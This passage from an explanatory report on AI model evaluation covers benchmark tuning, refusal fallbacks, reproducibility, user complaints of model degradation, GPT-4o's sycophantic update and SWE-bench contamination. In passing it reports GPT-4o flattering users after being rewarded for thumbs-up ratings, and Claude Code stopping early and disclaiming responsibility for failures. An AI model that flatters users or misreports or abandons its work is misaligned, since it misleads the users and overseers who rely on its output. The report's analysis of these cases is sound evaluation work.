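The International Network makes the same distinction in general terms. Testers should always judge answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do. In that case, they should make the adjustments on one set of tasks and report the score on another. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential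 mistakes. Whether an adapted setup like Astra's would work as well on new games depends on which tasks its designers used to develop it.

Refusals can also make an outsider's score differ from the developer's. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened each prompt for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked prompts. Through the programming interface that most testers used, a blocked prompt got a refusal unless the tester had switched on the same fallback.

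The testing company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with its fallback, in which Opus 4.8 answers questions that Fable 5 refuses, and with each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The difference is about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

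The first GPQA score is closer to what a biology student would have experienced in Anthropic's app, and the second to what a company would have experienced if it had built its own product and left the fallback off. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself would have done on the blocked questions.

Testers could easily miss such a switch. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. Claude Code, the harness, recorded this in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who separated the tasks found a pass rate of 22.8% where Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic could also adjust the filters at any time, so a careful re-run a month later might have given a different result. The company withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release.

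### Records that make a re-run cheap

Epoch AI numbers each version of its tests and keeps a dated list of changes. In November 2025, it raised the token budget on FrontierMath tenfold because newer models kept running out, and reran a selection of strong models. In February 2026, it rebuilt its harness for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. It then retested the most important models and stopped showing older results in its default chart. Without the list of changes, a reader comparing a score from January with one from March could have mistaken the effect of the new harness for progress in the models.

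Most published scores have no such history. Reuel and colleagues propose assembling one from existing sources in Evaluation Cards, which combine information about the benchmark, the model and the test run, and trace each score to what the tester measured. For example, a headline such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, in a test by Artificial Analysis. The cards also show who reported each score and flag missing settings and disagreements between sources, but they don't grade developers.

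Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where more than one organisation had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, but the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. If two testers ran the same model, with a true pass rate of 60%, on separate samples of 200 tasks, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about 31% of the time. Some of the 94 differences are probably real and others are noise, and readers would need standard errors in the cards to tell them apart.

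Governments have also begun to describe good records. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results, with comments open until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, testers following the draft should report uncertainty, limit their claims to what the benchmark covers, and think carefully before giving a model internet access, since it might look up the answers. The International Network built on this draft with advice specifically for outside testers, and refers them to the draft for more detail. Both documents are voluntary.

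Missing records have made experiments in other sciences hard to repeat. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes an eight-year attempt to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. Only 2% of the papers had open data, and none included a full protocol. The project got results for 50 experiments, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. A language-model test is far easier to repeat than an experiment on tumour cells, because its whole protocol can fit in a few files.

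### Cost, access and shared mistakes

Even when a developer documents a test well, re-running it can cost more than outsiders can afford. ARC Prize spent more than $50,000 trying to test o3 at its highest effort setting, and fewer than half of the tasks returned any result before the requests timed out, according to a statement by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop that Marcus quotes. Epoch AI's larger token budget for FrontierMath also lets a model use up to ten times as much computing per problem. Outsiders with less money have to use fewer tasks, fewer attempts or lower effort, and a developer can then blame any gap in results on the cheaper setup. The International Network calls it an open question which of its recommendations testers with less money should put first.

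Access can be harder to get than money. Anyone using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to expose its secret tasks this way, so it did not run its official tests. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show the same dependence on the developer on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch AI may not share them without OpenAI's written permission. Other testers can therefore check Epoch AI's work only on the dozen public problems.

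OpenAI also received the solutions to most of those problems, except for a planned set of 50 that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4. Epoch AI says it publishes every result regardless of who funds the work, and the low o3 score is good evidence that OpenAI's funding didn't stop it from publishing a bad result in that case. But readers couldn't take the arrangement with OpenAI into account until it was disclosed.

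Outsiders also make mistakes when they test models. Grok 4 solved one of FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems, a score of 2%. Network errors and timeouts had cut short eight of its attempts, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong because it had little time to repeat them. The true score was probably still low, since the model solved only one of the other 40 problems (2.5%), but in principle it could have solved nine of the 48. A developer that disputes an outside result is sometimes right, and people can check the logs for errors like these.

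The most serious mistakes are those that the developer and the outside tester share. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had estimated that about 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty. In June 2026, after a full review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. The institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12. When it corrected one of the public examples earlier, it had found that several models answered the question correctly as printed but were marked wrong because the question contained a mistake. OpenAI and Epoch AI had both used the old problems to test o3, so even perfect agreement between their results would not have revealed these errors.

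Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated system, starting with image analysis. This should prevent developers from training on the answers, but secret questions can also contain errors, and fewer people can notice them.

Finding a mistake that a re-run shares with the original takes a different test. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams distinguish between another team getting the same result with the original setup and reaching the same finding with a changed one. In Sakana's case, anyone who ran the company's test code would probably have got the same 150-fold speed-up, but main_horse found the error by timing the kernel independently.

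## Complaints that a deployed model has become worse

Users often complain that a product they pay for has quietly become worse, and most have no record of how well it worked before. Arena's voters became harder to please even when the models stayed the same, so users can sincerely complain about a product that hasn't changed. But some complaints have led engineers to faults that their tests had missed.

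### GPT-4 in 2023

An early dispute concerned GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Many users thought it was getting worse, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered. They asked each version whether various numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The average response shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the steps and gave only its final answer.

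Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) showed in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that the study did not prove GPT-4 had lost ability, although many readers took it as proof. The study's first edition tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Both versions usually guessed without doing the divisions, so the results reflected a change in the model's default guess.

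The 84.0% comes from a later edition, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The score shows that GPT-4 didn't always answer "prime", which would have scored only 50%, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those composites end in 5 or an even digit. A rule that called such numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%, though GPT-4 may not have used it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to block shortcuts like this.

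A second task in the later edition gives stronger evidence of a decline. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. When asked how many happy numbers lay in a short range, the March version of GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time and the June version 35.2%. Telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. GPT-4 had therefore become much worse at this task with this prompt, though another prompt might have restored its accuracy.

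Narayanan and Kapoor called this the difference between capability and behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in months of initial training, which developers don't repeat. Afterwards, developers regularly give it cheaper training that changes how it responds to a given request. In the coding test, for example, the June version added text around its programs, and the test counted that as a failure without checking whether the programs worked.

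The distinction is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it doesn't help someone whose product has stopped working. A company that had built software around the March version's answers could truthfully say that GPT-4 had become worse for its purposes, but it would have had no grounds for saying that the model had become worse in general, since the June version did better on questions that required combining several facts.

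### Three server faults in 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. When they kept increasing, it investigated and found three faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes. (A postmortem is an engineering report on what went wrong.)

One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally made the servers choose a very unlikely token, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third involved a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, which sometimes left out the most likely one. This depended partly on the size of the batch and on what the processor had just done, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

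The routing fault shows how users can notice a problem that barely affects an average. It first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, a pass rate of 60% would have fallen by only half a point, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. But a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions, so a few people got poor answers for a whole conversation while most noticed nothing. A routine change on August 29 then sent more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

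Anthropic's tests did not capture the problems users were reporting. The company said the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake does not show in the final score. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading failed conversations unless users submitted them. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

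### A daily test from outside

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to model developers, built a public tracker in response to the postmortem. The tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and pools the results by week and month, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. It adds no harness of its own, so it can detect changes to Claude Code as well as to the model.

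In late January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant fall over the past month, from 58% to 54%. A co-author of SWE-bench objected that the tracker used too few tasks and ran them only once a day, so random events such as overloaded servers could move the score. The critic recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Other programmers replied that a tracker should count the effects of overload, because customers experience them too. The tracker's developer said that running 50 tasks a day cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage rates. At that rate, the critic's version would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

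Under the tracker's thresholds, a daily result has to change by about 14 points to be significant, while a four-week result, based on 1,400 attempts, has to change by only 2.3 points. The monthly fall of 4 points was well above that threshold. But the thresholds treat the old pass rate of 58% as exact. If it came from only 350 attempts, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and a fall of 4 points would not be significant. Frequent checking also adds false alarms. At a 5% significance level, someone who checks the daily result all year should expect about 18 of them even if nothing changes.

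That same week, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team confirmed that a fault had entered the harness on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28. The fault can't have caused much of the monthly decline, although its discovery seemed to vindicate the tracker. It was present on at most three of about 30 days, so to lower the monthly average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the pass rate by 40 points on each of those days. That is nearly three times the change needed to trigger a daily alert. The rest of the decline was due either to chance or to something Shihipar did not mention.

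A tracker's own test conditions also have to stay constant for months. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, which tests Claude models on 50 graduate-level science questions twice a day, removed 27 entries from its record. Six came from early runs with 200 questions instead of 50. The other 21 were missing some answers because the tracker's account had reached its usage limit or the servers had partly failed. Scoring those missing answers as wrong would have made the model appear to decline.

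### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in March and April 2026. Developers told Fortune (2026) that Claude was failing to follow instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), some suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power, which the company denied.

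On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Made Claude Code feel less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after a long pause, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Caused forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
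| A word limit in the standing instructions | April 16 to April 20 | Lowered the quality of code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change in a dialog box, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. The tests had detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind.

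The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after a break. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it on every turn, so that it knows why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep recent text in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper, but they clear it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but a bug made Claude Code drop it again on every later turn. As a result, the model had less and less information about the reasons for its earlier actions.

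The shortened text also no longer matched the text in the cache, so each request cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Those reports were a useful clue because a less capable model would not by itself have explained them.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for more than an hour, and a benchmark that runs each task straight through never creates such a session. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff couldn't reproduce it reliably even with the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the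 cause.

The third change was meant to make the new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Anthropic instructed it to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the standing instructions to measure each line's effect. One of the tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

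Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were in that test, or how many lines and tests it tried. Among many such comparisons, a few 3% drops would appear by chance, though both models showed this one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting a line also has so little downside that modest evidence justifies it. Users could hardly have detected the problem from their own impressions, because someone who gave Claude Code 100 tasks in a week would have seen only about three more failures than usual, if the 3% means percentage points.

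Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the standing instructions, and would keep removing lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and that changes that might reduce quality would go through a trial period and then reach users gradually.

These measures fill a gap left by the 2025 reforms, which focused on servers. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that its servers were working properly, but the faults were in the harness. Both times, it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. LeadDev quotes a software executive who welcomed the second postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user thought it deceptive to change the standing instructions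 after publishing benchmark results obtained with older ones. The objection has some merit, because customers were no longer using the harness that had helped produce those scores.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The complaint backed by far the most data came on April 2, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis arguing that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to VentureBeat, it gave the wider complaints firmer support than anecdotes. The programmer Ben Vanik published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote it from Vanik's logs, which covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls.

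The logs show how often Claude read files before changing them:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Vanik also interrupted Claude more often, 5.9 times per 1,000 tool uses in the last period compared with 0.9 in the first. These are counts of recorded events, so they avoid the memory errors that affect most complaints. They show that something changed, but the software may not have been the only change.

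Vanik's work also changed before the last of these periods. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March, he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. New projects may require less reading and more writing. The baseline covers only a fortnight, because Claude had deleted most of his January logs. Judging by the percentages in the table, there were about 1,200 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the last. If the first fortnight was unusually good, ordinary results afterwards would look like a decline.

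Vanik had written a script that blocked Claude from stopping early or disclaiming responsibility for a failure, which it detected by matching phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because he had added each phrase after an incident in which Claude used it. The audit also doesn't give the date he first switched the script on, so the earlier count could be zero because the script wasn't running yet.

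### Hidden reasoning and shorter reasoning

The audit blamed the decline on reduced reasoning. The logs contained the text of Claude's reasoning until March 4. Over the following week the text disappeared in stages, and by March 12 it was gone. The audit claimed that this coincided precisely with the loss of quality.

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts as bcherny, replied that the reasoning had disappeared only because of a change to the interface. Claude Code had stopped displaying it, which also kept it out of the logs, but the model was still reasoning as before. Someone analyzing the logs could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reasoning.

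His reply doesn't account for all the evidence, because the audit included a second measure of reasoning length. Each block of reasoning came with a coded signature whose length closely tracked that of the text (a correlation of 0.97 in 7,146 blocks where both were available). By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, when the logs still showed all the reasoning, so hiding the text in March can't have caused the drop.

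To explain the earlier fall, Cherny pointed to two changes that could have affected how much the model reasoned. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model determine how long to reason. The lower default effort followed in early March. Only the first change was early enough to explain the February figures. A lower median isn't necessarily harmful, since the model could have reasoned less on easy steps and as much as before on hard ones. Cherny said that letting the model determine how long to reason generally worked better than fixed limits.

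The dates also rule out some explanations for the drop in reads per edit. Claude was already down to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort or hid the reasoning, and the bug that cleared old reasoning came even later. Vanik expanded to ten projects in early March, which may have contributed to the later fall to 2.0 but can't explain the one in February. The new model and its new way of reasoning both arrived on February 9, which fits the timing. His logs can't separate the effects of the two, and neither is among the three causes in Anthropic's postmortem.

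The audit had therefore measured a real change but wrongly linked it to the disappearance of the reasoning from the logs. Cherny's explanation was also incomplete. When he replied in early April, the bug had been clearing old reasoning for more than a week. His advice to raise the effort setting would have helped some users but would not have fixed the bug. Willison (2026) concluded after the postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models were not the cause.

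Other numbers from those weeks were much less reliable. On April 12, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test of how often models invent facts, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30, according to VentureBeat. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen by only 2.2 points, mostly because of one answer.

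### What the tracker could have detected

Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News began discussing the audit on April 6. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff said the audit matched his own experience, but that MarginLab's tracker showed "Nominal", meaning no significant decline. The lower effort setting and the bug were both still in effect at the time.

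If the tracker never paused for an hour during a task, it had almost no chance of catching the bug, however many tasks it ran. The later word limit lasted about five days, or 250 attempts. By the usual formula, a change over that many attempts has to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3-point drop.

The lower effort setting, by contrast, lasted long enough for about 1,700 attempts. If the tracker used the default setting and had enough earlier results from Opus 4.6, it should have detected a loss of several points. It didn't, which suggests that medium effort did little harm on those 50 tasks and agrees with Anthropic's own tests. The result is much weaker evidence about work like Vanik's, where agents ran unattended for half an hour or more under thousands of words of project rules.

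One forum user suggested that Anthropic could recognise such a tracker and give it better service than other customers. The tracker's developer says it runs on an ordinary $200 monthly subscription, which makes special treatment harder but doesn't rule it out. One could check by comparing its results with those of a second tracker that used private tasks.

### From a complaint to a cause

The number of complaints is a poor measure of quality, because it also rises when a product gains users or a complaint goes viral. Their content is more useful. "Claude got dumber" could describe any of the faults from 2025 and 2026, but a Thai word in an English answer points to the step that picks tokens. Forgetfulness that begins when a user returns from lunch and lasts for the rest of the session points to something that happens during a pause. Anthropic says that people who sent specific, reproducible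 examples like these helped it find the 2026 faults. Complaints can also draw attention to behaviour that a developer's tests don't measure, as with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

Logs can then show when the change began, which rules out later events as causes. They are most useful when they record the model's name, the software version, the settings and the kind of work. Vanik's logs were detailed enough to show that the hidden reasoning came too late to explain most of the decline in reading, although the audit's conclusion, based on the same logs, was the opposite.

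To identify the cause, developers need to compare the old and new versions under the conditions that led to the complaint. For the bug, they would start a task, leave it for more than an hour, and resume it in a version with the change and a version without it. For Vanik's complaint, they would restore his projects to their state in early February and give the same requests several times to the old model and the new one, with the new way of reasoning switched on and off. If the new model again read far fewer files on the same work, a change in his work could not be the whole explanation. They would also have to check whether the finished code was worse, since reading fewer files is a fault only if it makes the edits worse.

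## When a fixed test measures the wrong thing

Some expert testers' impressions were a better guide than measurements when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. These testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but it did well on fixed tests and in a trial with real users, and OpenAI released it. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive plans.

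### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checked the update. Offline tests, which need no real users, scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Other tests checked for dangerous answers. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what OpenAI calls a vibe check. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

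The offline tests generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The testers didn't name it either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over a few people's unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and one of them rewarded the model for the kind of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers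 have improved.

OpenAI has since given testers' judgement more weight. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

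He is probably right about this release, but one release can't show how far to trust testers in general. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how many of the others also felt wrong to somebody. If testers are uneasy about most updates, their unease is a poor reason to cancel one, though it can still be a good reason to wait and investigate. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a short delay would have been a small drawback compared with the possible harm.

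### What project maintainers would accept

A test can also measure only part of a job. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. But the maintainers who decide whether to merge a change also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features alone.

In March 2026, METR compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were asked to review them as they would in real life, except that they ignored missing tests and had no automated checks.

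METR also had to allow for inconsistent reviewers. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34% would get a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Averaged over the five models, the pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than the corrected acceptance rate and 35 points higher than the uncorrected one. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% before the correction and 33% after it.

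The correction is uncertain, but not by enough to close the gap. With 47 changes, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its error bars. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, or grow to about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the correction too small.

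By METR's averages, if an agent has a 60% pass rate on this benchmark, a maintainer would accept its first attempt about 35% of the time, even after the correction. Some rejections were only about style, but others came because the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else. A 60% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent can fix 60% of a project's problems without help.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults, and the newest model in the comparison dates from 2025.

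METR's data give some reason for caution about using pass rates to rank models, as well as about taking them at face value in absolute terms. METR converted the results of the automated tests and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the automated tests (39 minutes against 31), but a shorter one by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 6). These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the longest horizon by both standards, at 50 minutes by the tests and 8 by the maintainers' decisions.

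It's less clear whether the gap is growing. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified began as an attempt to repair an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

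OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one. At least 59.4% had serious faults. In some, the tests required a detail that the problem didn't mention. One set of tests would run only if the repair contained a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair with a different function name failed. Other tests covered work beyond the problem described. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests checked repairs for three.

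The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

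Models could score higher by remembering the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered this setting from a later version of the software.

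OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Since GPT-5 had the official solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the problem. This shows that answers had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

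A score near its ceiling also makes real progress look small. Suppose a model fails 10% of the sound problems and its successor fails 5%. With a ceiling of 84%, halving the failures raises the score only from about 75% to 79%, which is about two standard errors for a typical paired comparison on 500 tasks. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software and was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work.

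Faulty tests can hide ability as well as exaggerate it. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the scoring program rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes another Anthropic engineer who was about to report a substantial gain by a newer model when he read the records of its attempts. The model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

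A benchmark that no longer measures improvement can still catch regressions. Anthropic recommends keeping tasks that a system almost always passes, because a sudden drop in the score means something has broken. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for comparing new models. OpenAI found some leaked answers in that benchmark too, but fewer, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though these tasks cost much more.

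### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon tests became too easy for the models. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that took people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

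In November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models kept improving exponentially on work that a program can check, such as coding, but were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

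Reinforcement learning and automated benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer. Developers therefore find it easiest to improve models on the tasks that are easiest to test. Scores on a benchmark made only of such tasks could rise quickly while models improved much less at other work, such as choosing a good research direction.

But testing judgement brings back the problems of relying on human opinion. METR's staff decided which designs were useful, and another group might have been more generous. The maintainers were also relying on opinion when they rejected about a third of the human-written changes.

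The time-horizon figures also depend on how one converts human time into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

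ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's human times would affect its results. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Measurements can therefore be a fair guide to the pace of change on one kind of task even when they are a poor guide to what a model can do today. However, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend as well.

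*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based figures with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark figures were converted from another index, and some of the difference may come from how each company defined a task and a success. A large gap is still plausible, because in METR's maintainer study Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8 when the only change was who judged the code.

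### Whether product teams need written tests

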